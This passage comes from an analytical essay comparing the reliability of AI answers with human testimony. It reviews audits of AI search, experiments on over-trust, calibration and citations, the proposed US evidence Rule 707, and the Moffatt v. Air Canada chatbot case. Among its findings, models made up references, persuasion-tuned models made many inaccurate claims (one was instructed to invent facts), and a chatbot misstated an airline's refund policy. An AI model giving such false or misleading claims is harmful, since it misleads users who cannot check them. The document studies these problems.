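The 61% figure for newspapers and the 11% figure for AI Overviews are not directly comparable, because Maier counted stories with at least one error, while Xu and colleagues counted individual claims. Suppose a story contains 20 facts that a source could check, and errors fall on them independently. Then 61% of stories will contain an error if about 4.6% of the facts are wrong, since 1 − 0.954^20 is about 0.61. The overviews had about 13 claims each, so on the same assumption, an 11% rate per claim would leave about 78% of overviews with at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89^13). Newspapers therefore have the lower rate when both figures use the same unit, but the conversions are rough because real errors cluster, and an unsupported claim may be true anyway.

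The strictness of the checker matters about as much. Three audits of one Google product in one year found that 11%, 33% and 43% of its claims were unsupported. Some of that gap comes from harder questions and some from stricter checkers, and separating the two would require running one checker on all three sets. The EBU's headline figure could have been 45% or 81%, depending on whether minor issues count. Since the rate for a single product can be about four times as high in one audit as in another, a twofold difference between a machine in one study and people in another is very weak evidence that they really differ.

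Audit results also depend on the choice of questions. Leaving sourcing aside, the EBU's journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?". An auditor can get almost any rate in between by changing the mix of questions. Human authors mostly pick their own subjects and can drop a paragraph they aren't sure of, whereas chatbots in an audit are given questions the auditor chose.

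Unlike a chatbot's answer, published work has also been edited before it reaches readers. Most users would otherwise ask a friend or spend ten minutes searching, and medical papers and newspapers are poor stand-ins for either.

A fair test would not be very hard to design. Reporters or librarians would answer the EBU's 30 questions with a web browser and a ten-minute limit. The same journalists would then grade these answers mixed with the chatbots', with anything that identifies the author removed. The participants would need to be paid, and a few of the reporters' results would probably be embarrassing.

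### Whether machines are less reliable, and for how long

 

The 2025 search tools were clearly far worse than a person with Google at tracing a quotation, and GPT-4o invented references at a rate that would be unacceptable in an academic. The evidence is mixed on whether cited pages support the claims attached to them. The health overviews failed on this much more often than medical authors did (43% against 16.9%), while the trending-search overviews failed somewhat less often (11%).

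Even a clear gap in reliability between machines and people wouldn't by itself justify a different standard, since a hearer would discount an unreliable librarian too. Error rates also vary widely between machines. In the voting test, Claude's error rate was about three times ChatGPT's, but a rule for machines in general would treat the two alike. A rule based on measured error rates would fit the evidence better and could apply to people too.

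The audits give more support to Magnus's point that readers have few ways of judging a chatbot's answer. ChatGPT's 134 wrong identifications were mostly worded as confidently as its right ones, and the poor quality of Gemini's links was little guide to whether its facts were right. A reader can't adjust for an error rate that varies from 9% to 48% between questions if nothing in the answer shows which kind of question she has asked.

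As models improve, the premise that machines are less reliable than people weakens. AI Overviews got more accurate between October and February, the BBC found fewer significant issues, and invented references have become rare. Baethge and Jergas found no such trend among medical authors. If this continues, machines will be more accurate than people on many of these tasks, and a stricter rule for machines based only on their error rate should then lapse.

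The case for showing sources doesn't weaken in the same way. In Oumi's figures, which cover only one product and one upgrade, accuracy rose by six points while the share of overviews that were both right and fully supported fell by about 14 points. A regulator who looked only at accuracy would have relaxed the rules as the answers became harder to check.

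## Experiments on how far people believe machine answers

A chatbot's mistakes matter mostly when people believe them. A common argument for making machines show their sources rests on three claims: people believe chatbots more than they should, they over-trust chatbots more than they over-trust other people, and links would correct this. Some of these claims could be true without the others. If people over-trust chatbots and other people equally, that is a reason for better habits in general, but not for a special rule about machines. Links also can't directly correct anyone who doesn't open them.

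Over-trust means believing or relying on a source more than its accuracy justifies. Measuring it requires knowing both how strongly people believe a set of answers and how many of those answers are right. Several of the experiments below measured only how strongly people believed the answers.

### The calibration gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration gap, which is the difference between how well a language model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well users' confidence in the model does. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation. Some were multiple-choice exam questions and others were trivia. Participants estimated the probability that the model was right. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities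 it assigned to possible answers, but didn't show it to participants.

To score calibration, the researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence. They find the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, then average these differences, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. Suppose someone is 90% confident in 30 answers, of which 18 are right, and 50% confident in another 10, of which 5 are right. The calibration error is (30/40) × 0.3 + (10/40) × 0, or 0.225.

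A user who says "60%" every time about a model that is right 60% of the time would score perfectly on this measure without knowing which answers are wrong. So Steyvers and colleagues also measured discrimination, the chance that a user gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A user who guesses would score 0.5.

| | GPT-3.5, exam questions | PaLM 2, exam questions | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
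|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, users | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, users with matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, users | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination, users with matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

People thought GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right much more often than they were. With GPT-4o mini, the calibration gap nearly closed, but users were still not much better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

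Part of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted to cover every level of model confidence, so they picked many hard ones. GPT-4o mini got 63% of them right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Someone who knew the model's usual accuracy from experience would have overrated it here. This explanation doesn't work for PaLM 2, the model people misjudged the most, because it did about as well on the chosen questions as on the full set.

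In a second experiment, some explanations were about 100 words long, some were about 30, and some gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Human writing has the same effect. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which readers found longer peer reviews more persuasive even when they contained no more information.

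The explanations also varied in wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and people were more likely to believe the confident ones. The rows for matched wording give the results when the wording follows the model's own confidence. These figures are probably slightly too favourable, because the researchers simulated the match by selecting ratings afterwards and tuned the cut-offs on the same data. Better calibration also didn't help people answer the exam questions themselves, because they mostly knew too little to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they had rejected. Knowing that an answer is unreliable helps mainly when people can check it elsewhere.

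The experiment is good evidence that people over-trusted these models on hard questions outside their own knowledge, but not that they over-trust current ones. If a current model is right 95% of the time, someone who is 85% confident in it trusts it too little. Since no human expert wrote any of the explanations, the experiment also can't show that people trust machines more readily than they trust each other.

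### Doctors and GPT-3

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared machine answers with human ones. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

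In one experiment, 98 members of the public guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer, and did no better than chance. In another, 96 people rated answers without knowing where they came from. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, the accurate GPT-3 answers averaged 4.26, the less accurate ones 4.06 and the doctors' 3.85. The difference between the less accurate answers and the doctors' could be due to chance. People were about equally willing to follow the advice in all three groups of answers.

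These results are less damning than the paper's title. An answer went into the low-accuracy group if three of the four doctors said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some answers in that group may have contained no clear mistake. The doctors on HealthTap had also typed short and sometimes garbled replies, which participants found harder to understand. When other doctors rated both sets of answers without knowing who had written them, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Trusting GPT-3 about as much as the doctors was reasonable if the two were about equally accurate on average, but participants failed to distinguish GPT-3's good answers from its bad ones.

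These participants didn't know the source of the answers, so their ratings don't measure how much they trust machines. In a third experiment, 100 people saw answers randomly labelled as coming from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor with AI's help. Participants trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. For its less accurate answers, the "doctor" label made no clear difference.

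### People who discount machines

Before chatbots became popular, psychologists had found that people sometimes trust algorithms less than humans and sometimes more. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who watch an algorithm make mistakes lose confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster who makes similar mistakes. They called this "algorithm aversion". In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore used the term "algorithm appreciation" for their finding that people often gave the same numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

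Evidence on AI search suggests that people trust an answer less when they think it comes from a machine. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults the text of Google's AI Overviews for nine searches, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some participants were told the text came from AI search, while others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. Participants trusted the text significantly less when it was presented as AI, and were less willing to share it with a friend. This counts against the idea that people give machines special credit, though the lower trust may be reasonable, since a reader who can't check a text can use its origin as evidence. The drop in trust was larger among people without a degree and people who rarely used AI, so it may shrink as more people get used to chatbots.

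Some of Li and Aral's participants saw coloured highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in each part of the text. The highlighting reduced trust even when it marked high confidence. People may not always use information about confidence sensibly, although they did when Steyvers and colleagues expressed it in words.

A more recent study also found that people were cautious where mistakes would have serious consequences. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without an indicator of its confidence or sources. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw. In interviews for the same study, a 17-year-old predicted a reaction that would amount to algorithm aversion if a confident answer turned out to be wrong: "I'll be very mad.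 And I would probably not use AI again."

### More claims, more false claims

People's stated trust in a chatbot may differ from how far it can change their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Software and professional fact-checkers then assessed 466,769 of the models' claims.

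Telling a model to use facts and evidence persuaded people more than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But it also made the claims less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. In open models, selecting the replies that a second model predicted would be most persuasive increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced accuracy by 2.2 points.

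The number of checkable claims a model made predicted how persuasive it was, but the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, its accuracy fell a little further but it was no more persuasive. In the most persuasive set-ups, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16%. Listeners therefore heard about 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9. They also heard about three times as many true claims, but had no easy way to tell which were true.

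In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the same group (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who moved them 8.3 points and could win £1,000 for doing well. The models were also more persuasive than professional canvassers. After five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the models and from 7.3 to almost nothing for the humans.

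A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it was exactly as persuasive as debaters who had had extra coaching. Across people and machines, the number of checkable claims again predicted persuasion very well. After controlling for that number, people and machines did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

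Listeners could hardly detect falsehoods from either the models or the human persuaders. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

These experiments therefore don't support the claim that people over-trust machines more than they over-trust people. Listeners seem to give unwarranted credit to anyone who makes a lot of claims, and machines can make far more of them. That difference in volume is still a reason to treat machines differently, much like the argument from scale. At normal speed, the models made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation. If each claim needed a source, the listener would get 37 links, and would have about 23 seconds for each even if they spent the whole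 conversation checking them.

### What citations do to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any topic and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some, the citations were web pages that a search had found for that answer. For others, they were pages from earlier participants' questions, usually unrelated to the answer.

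In a study by Ding and colleagues, average trust in machine answers was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain from the first citation was modest but statistically significant, and four more had no clear further effect. Ding and colleagues say the increase held even for random citations, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, a relevant citation adds 0.39 points and making it random subtracts 0.27, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points better than none, a difference that could easily be chance. The citations appeared as small numerals, and people had to move the mouse over them to see the web address. They did this for only 9.8% of the answers with citations, so most of the time they couldn't have known whether a citation was relevant.

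People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Checking may have lowered their trust, but it is just as likely that people checked the answers they already doubted. People who checked a random citation trusted the answer about as much as people who saw no citation (7.55 and 7.73, a difference within chance). An irrelevant citation seems to stop raising trust once someone checks it, but it doesn't seem to reduce trust much below the level for an answer with no citation.

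In Li and Aral's larger experiment, which gives firmer evidence, adding references to the AI answers raised trust significantly, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was stronger among less educated participants, who also trusted AI search less to begin with.

Outside the laboratory, people also seem to like citations regardless of what they contain. Search Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous AI search systems and vote for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes with a model that predicts the winner from the differences between the two answers. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so a difference of one unit on the study's normalized scale multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.209, or about 1.23. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the one with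 more citations by that amount wins 55% of the time.

Miroyan and colleagues then checked the cited pages for about 800 conversations to see which citations were associated with user votes. Citations that supported their claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These results don't prove that users voted for the citations themselves, because systems that cite more may also write better answers. Votes also don't measure belief. But a company that trains its model on votes like these will reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

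### How often people open the links

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and most said they verify chatbots' answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources. Records of what people actually do, however, are less encouraging.

The Pew Research Center study *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, with their consent. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% for pages without one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% for pages without one.

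The 1% is probably a slight underestimate, since the researchers counted only the first three cited links and collected the overviews in April, by which time some may have changed. It also doesn't measure negligence, because someone who wants to know how many ounces are in a pound has no reason to read a source. People weren't randomly assigned to see overviews, so the drop from 15% to 8% may partly reflect the kinds of questions that produce them, though it remained significant after the researchers controlled for search wording and differences between users.

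People open few links even when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 students this task with nine chatbots. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few to rank chatbots, but the low rates fit the Pew data.

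None of these studies includes a human comparison, and readers probably don't follow up many footnotes in history books either.

### How an unread citation can make things worse

The formula for testimony in the first section shows how much a link should change a reader's confidence in an answer. Let h be the chance that a true answer comes with a link, and f the chance that a false one does. Suppose a reader thinks an answer is 80% likely to be true, and that h is 95% and f is 90%. Seeing the link should raise her confidence only to 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.18), or about 81%. If a rule requires a link on every answer, h and f are both 100%, and seeing a link should not change her confidence.

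A reader can learn a lot by opening the page a machine cites. If she starts out 80% confident in an answer, and cited pages support 95% of true answers and 30% of false ones, finding support should raise her confidence to about 93%, and finding none should lower it to about 22%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore in the page, but the experiments show people responding to the link. If the answer is wrong, a reader who becomes more confident without opening the page ends up further from the truth.

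Links can also lead people to skip checks they would otherwise have made. One of Warren's interviewees described this effect for a different signal, a label showing that the chatbot was highly confident: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers without links and 100 are wrong. If readers look up a fifth of the answers elsewhere and catch the errors in those, they believe 80 wrong answers. If adding links reassures readers so much that they check only 6% of answers by any means, they believe 94. To keep that number at 80, a rule requiring links would also have to make the chatbot more accurate, with at most 85 wrong answers in every 1,000.

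Requiring a machine to cite sources might well make its answers more accurate, because a system that has to cite a page usually has to search for one, and searching can correct its mistakes. No experiment here measured this effect together with the effect of citations on readers' trust, so the net result is unknown. Reading the sources does seem to help. In an experiment by Kim and others, cited by Warren and colleagues, people who verified a chatbot's sources got better at judging when to rely on it, though some over-reliance remained. But in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), when people judged whether claims were true with the help of retrieved passages or a model's explanations, their average confidence in their wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People without any help mostly knew that they were guessing.

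The experiments therefore don't support the claim that requiring machines to cite sources would by itself correct over-trust, and they give some reason to fear it would make over-trust worse. The better argument for the requirement is that links can protect readers who never open them, provided somebody else does. The audits of AI search were possible only because the answers cited pages that auditors could read. A rule that requires only links would mostly increase the trust that people already place in them. That trust would be more deserved if the rule also required someone to check that the pages support the claims, either before readers see them or on a regular sample afterwards.

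## The proposed US court rule on AI evidence offered without an expert

Courts have long had somebody check evidence before the audience hears it. In a US federal trial, the judge decides what reaches the jury under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which spell out what human witnesses must show. That makes it fairly easy to see whether a rule for machines asks for more. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published such a rule for comment. Proposed Rule 707 covers conclusions that a machine has reached and that a party wants to put before a jury without an expert. (Court filings with invented citations are a separate problem, because a filing isn't evidence.)

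### What a court asks of people

Suppose a man robs a shop and the camera over the till records his face. The shopkeeper can testify because she was there. Rule 602 requires an ordinary witness to have personal knowledge of what she describes, and her own word is usually enough to show it. She swears to tell the truth and can go to prison for lying. The defence cross-examines her, asking how far away she stood and whether she had her glasses on. Nobody has to prove that she is good at recognizing faces. The law mostly leaves the jury to allow for her mistakes.

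An expert can give opinions about things she didn't see, so she faces a harder test. Say the prosecution calls a facial examiner, who has compared the camera image with the defendant's passport photograph. Under Rule 702 she must be qualified, and the prosecution must convince the judge that it is more likely than not that her testimony

(a) will help the jury,

(b) rests on sufficient facts or data,

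(c) comes from reliable principles and methods, and

(d) applies them reliably to this case.

Judges commonly ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong and whether other specialists accept it. If the examiner's method passes, she also testifies under oath and faces cross-examination. The rules require more evidence of competence on harder subjects, as Elizabeth Fricker does.

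### The technician who pressed the button

Suppose a police technician uploads the camera image to a facial recognition program, which names the defendant. She can truthfully swear that she ran the search and that this is the printout, but she doesn't know how the program works. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Jesse Furman (2026) uses a witness like her, who only "pressed the button", to show the gap that Rule 707 was meant to close. Furman is a federal judge in New York who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules.

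If the facial examiner relies on the program, Rule 702 covers her reliance. It doesn't clearly apply when the technician presents the printout, or when a party submits it with a written certificate and no witness. Another rule requires proof that a process "produces an accurate result", but only enough for a reasonable juror to believe it does. The prosecution could therefore get a program's opinion to the jury more easily than a human expert's, so the current rules may already contain a double standard that favours the machine.

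The technician also can't explain how strong the evidence from a match is. Suppose the program wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000. If she searched a database of a million photographs, it would produce about ten false matches. Even if it also found the robber, each of the eleven names would have only about a 9% chance of being his, before considering any other evidence. But if the police had already arrested the defendant with the shop's cash, and she compared only his photograph, a match would be very strong evidence, even though the printout might look the same as one from the database search.

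### Why the hearsay rule doesn't help

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. If the shopkeeper told a neighbour that the robber was Dan from the garage, the neighbour normally couldn't repeat this in court, because the defence can't test the shopkeeper's eyesight by questioning the neighbour. A technician who repeats a program's conclusion seems to be doing much the same thing.

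But Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts, which leaves programs out. Whether machines can assert therefore has a practical consequence here. Furman argues that the hearsay rule doesn't fit for a different reason. The remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and no one can cross-examine an AI process. Applying the rule to machines could exclude their output altogether, however reliable it was.

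Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, had already analysed this problem in *Machine Testimony*, a 2017 article in the Yale Law Journal. She argued that the value of some machine output, like that of human testimony, depends on the credibility of its source. A human witness may lie, speak ambiguously, misremember or have seen badly, while a machine's output may be false by design, unclear or based on faulty analysis. Roth called the risks with machines "black box dangers" and thought courts should test for them in ways that suit machines. Her suggestions include standards for building and operating a system, access to it before trial, ways to discredit it in court, warnings to jurors and, for some evidence, corroboration.

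Her approach is close to the view of machines as instruments, but she doesn't assume that checking an instrument once is enough. She also doesn't have to decide whether a program asserts anything, because her approach depends on whether the jury has to trust the program in order to use its output.

Cross-examination is valuable partly because the questioner can follow up on an unexpected answer. A lawyer could also question a chatbot, but its account of how it reached a conclusion may not match what it actually did. The defence could test a facial recognition program by running 3,000 photographs of other people through it and counting the false matches. It couldn't test a shopkeeper who identified a robber this way, because the robbery can't be repeated. Given enough access, an opponent may be able to test a program more thoroughly than any witness. But the company that sells the program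 may refuse that access, while a court can order the shopkeeper to appear.

### The 2025 text and the 2026 redraft

The August 2025 text covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert. If Rule 702 would have applied to the same evidence from a witness, the output had to meet that rule's four requirements. According to the National Law Review's summary, such evidence would face the same admissibility standard as expert testimony. The text exempted simple scientific instruments.

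The committee reviewed three possible revisions on 7 May 2026 and preferred the middle one. It keeps the four requirements but adds that the party offering the evidence must normally have an expert explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice.

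| | Human expert | Rule 707, August 2025 | Rule 707, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reliability requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who explains the method to the judge | Usually the expert | The text doesn't specify | Ordinarily a human expert |
| Duty to notify the other side | Yes, under the rules of procedure | Mentioned only in the explanatory note | Yes |
| Expert for the other side to question before the jury | Yes | Not required | Not required |

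The draft note to the May version lists what judges should consider. The defence in the robbery case could ask whether the program's training photographs included enough people like the defendant, and whether anyone had tested it on images as blurred as the one from the shop. It could also ask whether independent evaluators had access to the program and whether anyone could reproduce the result. If nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude that answer. An expert can overcome this by showing how the developers trained the system and that tests found a low error rate.

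### Parity before the trial and at the trial

The August 2025 text comes close to treating machine output and expert testimony equally. It would have held the printout to the same reliability requirements as the facial examiner's opinion before either reached the jury. During the trial, however, the program would have faced less scrutiny, because the examiner has to answer a lawyer's questions about how often she has been wrong.

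The May redraft sets a higher standard before trial for the program as a source than for the examiner. The prosecution would ordinarily need an expert to vouch for the program, but it doesn't need another expert to vouch for the examiner. The notice requirement doesn't raise the standard, since the rules of civil and criminal procedure already make parties disclose their experts.

The redraft requires an expert to explain the program's method only for the judge's decision about admissibility. Roth told the committee that she didn't read it as requiring the expert to testify every time, since parties can already submit an expert's conclusions by affidavit in such hearings. One could defend the requirement as a way of restoring parity, because a human expert explains her own method and somebody has to do that for a program. But once the judge has admitted the printout, the jury might see it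 without hearing from anyone who understands it. The draft note describes this as a concern and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

The strictest of the three revisions would have required an expert at the trial as well. Furman's committee noted that this would effectively collapse Rule 707 into Rule 702. It would also come closest to parity between machine and human evidence for the defendant, because he could cross-examine someone whichever kind the prosecution used.

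The redraft seems too strict about validation tests. If independent evaluators have tried a program on thousands of images like the one from the shop and found almost no errors, that is better evidence of reliability than many human experts can offer. Such a program shouldn't need exceptional circumstances. Courts also don't always apply Rule 702 to human experts as written. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded that bite-mark analysis lacked an adequate scientific foundation, yet some courts kept admitting it. If judges enforced Rule 707 strictly and Rule 702 loosely, machines would face a higher standard in practice, even though the four requirements are the same.

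### Is there a problem to solve?

By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments on the published text. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Witnesses at the January hearings were not much more supportive. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) describes a session at which lawyers were sceptical.

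The Justice Department opposes Rule 707. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the department's warning that the rule "is likely to create problems where few problems currently exist". Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the department on the committee, said that judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. One witness's written testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) quotes a prediction that nobody would risk offering such technical evidence without an expert.

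The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already offering AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders are seeing such evidence now.

Prosecutors would often offer this evidence and defenders would often object to it, so both sides have an interest in the answer. A shortage of reported rulings doesn't settle the matter, because most federal criminal cases end in guilty pleas, and a defendant may plead guilty after seeing a printout that no judge has examined. Lawyers are also less likely to object when no rule clearly supports the objection. Still, a committee needs real cases to write a detailed rule, and it would help to know how often judges have admitted such evidence without a hearing.

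Some critics thought the published text would make things worse. The Washington Legal Foundation supported the rule's goals but argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that it would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that explains how to present AI output without an expert might well persuade more lawyers to try it. The redraft's expert requirement is largely an answer to this objection.

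### What counts as machine-generated

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover an email, a fax or a copy of a phone's contents. The May redraft instead covers "artificial intelligence", which it defines, following a 2020 statute, as a machine-based system that can pursue human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, this might include a thermostat. Shapiro objected that many tools common in court combine AI with other technology, and that the definition differs from the one the department uses.

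The redraft also exempts facts that a judge can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, such as distances from Google Maps. Shapiro thought this exemption was too subjective to protect accepted technologies. Roth expected judges to disagree for a while and then settle on a list.

Owens drew a more useful distinction between copying data and analysing it. If police use Cellebrite to extract an exact copy of the defendant's messages from a phone, the copy may need no expert, since anyone can compare it with the phone. If software then analyses the messages for patterns or infers who is connected to whom, it is doing an expert's work, and Owens thought that Rule 702's requirements should apply. Roth made the same point about software that picks out someone's key contacts. This test depends on the kind of claim in the software's output, not on how its makers built it.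 It also explains why the original text exempted thermometers, without requiring anyone to decide what counts as a simple instrument.

### Who pays for the expert

Requiring an expert costs the most, relative to the amount at stake, in small cases. Suppose a warehouse worker sues for $10,000 in unpaid overtime and uses an AI system to reconstruct her hours from thousands of door-scanner records. An expert who charges $400 an hour and spends 20 hours on the case would cost her $8,000. If she can't pay that, the jury may never see evidence that is probably right. Her employer can more easily afford an expert to criticize the analysis.

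An affidavit would cost less than testimony in court. The system's developer could also prepare one explanation for hundreds of cases, but it would give little information about whether the system had handled this warehouse's records correctly. Allowing validation tests more readily would also help her, if someone has published them.

In the robbery case, the same requirement would help the poorer side. The prosecution would have to pay to explain its program, and notice would give a public defender time to find someone who could challenge it. Roth wanted judges to be able to excuse late notice for good cause, because a defendant may not know before trial that he will need an expert. So the redraft could help or hurt people without money, depending largely on which side offers the evidence.

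Access to the system is another expense. In testimony submitted for the second hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a witness asked whether OpenAI would have to hand over its training materials or source code when a case involved ChatGPT. A dispute about that could easily cost more than the overtime claim. For many purposes, letting the other side run its own tests would be cheaper and more informative.

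### Fakes made by AI and fakes made by hand

The committee is also considering a rule for deepfakes, which are convincing fakes that people make with AI. A deepfake of the robbery would be a person's false evidence rather than a machine's conclusion about who did it, so the question is whether the recording is authentic.

Courts normally require little proof of authenticity. Testimony from a witness who recognizes the people in a video may be enough. Under the draft Rule 901(c), a party who challenges an item would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. A skilled forgery made without AI would face only the usual, lower standard.

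Some members doubted that the difference was justified, because judges have long dealt with forgeries. James Dever, who chairs the committee above Furman's, suggested they consider why the heavier burden should apply only to AI. Furman answered that deepfakes are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually powerful in front of a jury. He also raised the possibility of covering every kind of fake, which would remove the need to define generative AI. That seems the better option if the real concern is that fakes are hard to detect, though the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, warned that it would change settled law in other areas.

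Deepfake challenges appear to be rare so far. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, 15 had faced one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfake evidence could cause difficulty. Shapiro pointed out that if detection is unreliable, a challenger will also struggle to produce the initial evidence required under the draft. Capra replied that there can be other clues, such as which device a file came from.

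### From May to the autumn

The committee decided unanimously in May to keep studying Rule 707 and recommended no action in its report to the June meeting of Dever's committee. It planned to hear from technologists and practising lawyers in the autumn. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* announces that meeting, which the committee set for 15 October.

In its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* for the October symposium, the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ) asked whether the other side can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial if there is no expert to cross-examine. The May redraft relies mostly on the judge's warning to address that problem.

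The proposed rule may be abandoned. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the effort amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. Even if the committee continues, no version could take effect for more than three years, according to a May estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Until one does, the technician's printout can still reach a jury under a less demanding standard than the facial examiner's opinion, unless the judge requires more.

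## Who answers for false statements made by a chatbot

Proposed Rule 707 would have a judge check a program's conclusions before a jury hears them. No one checks a chatbot's answers this way before a customer or lawyer receives them, so courts mostly get involved after an answer has turned out to be false and someone wants compensation or a penalty. They then need to hold a person or company responsible, since a chatbot has no money and blame has no effect on it.

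### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the website's chatbot, travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after their trip, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada didn't accept applications after the trip. Moffatt paid the normal fare both ways and applied well within the 90 days, but didn't get a refund.

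Christopher Rivers decided the dispute for British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

a) A duty of care. Air Canada owed Moffatt one because it was selling them a service.

b) An untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement. The airline's own page on bereavement travel contradicted the chatbot, and one of its representatives had admitted by email that the chatbot's words were misleading.

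c) Negligence in making the statement. Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

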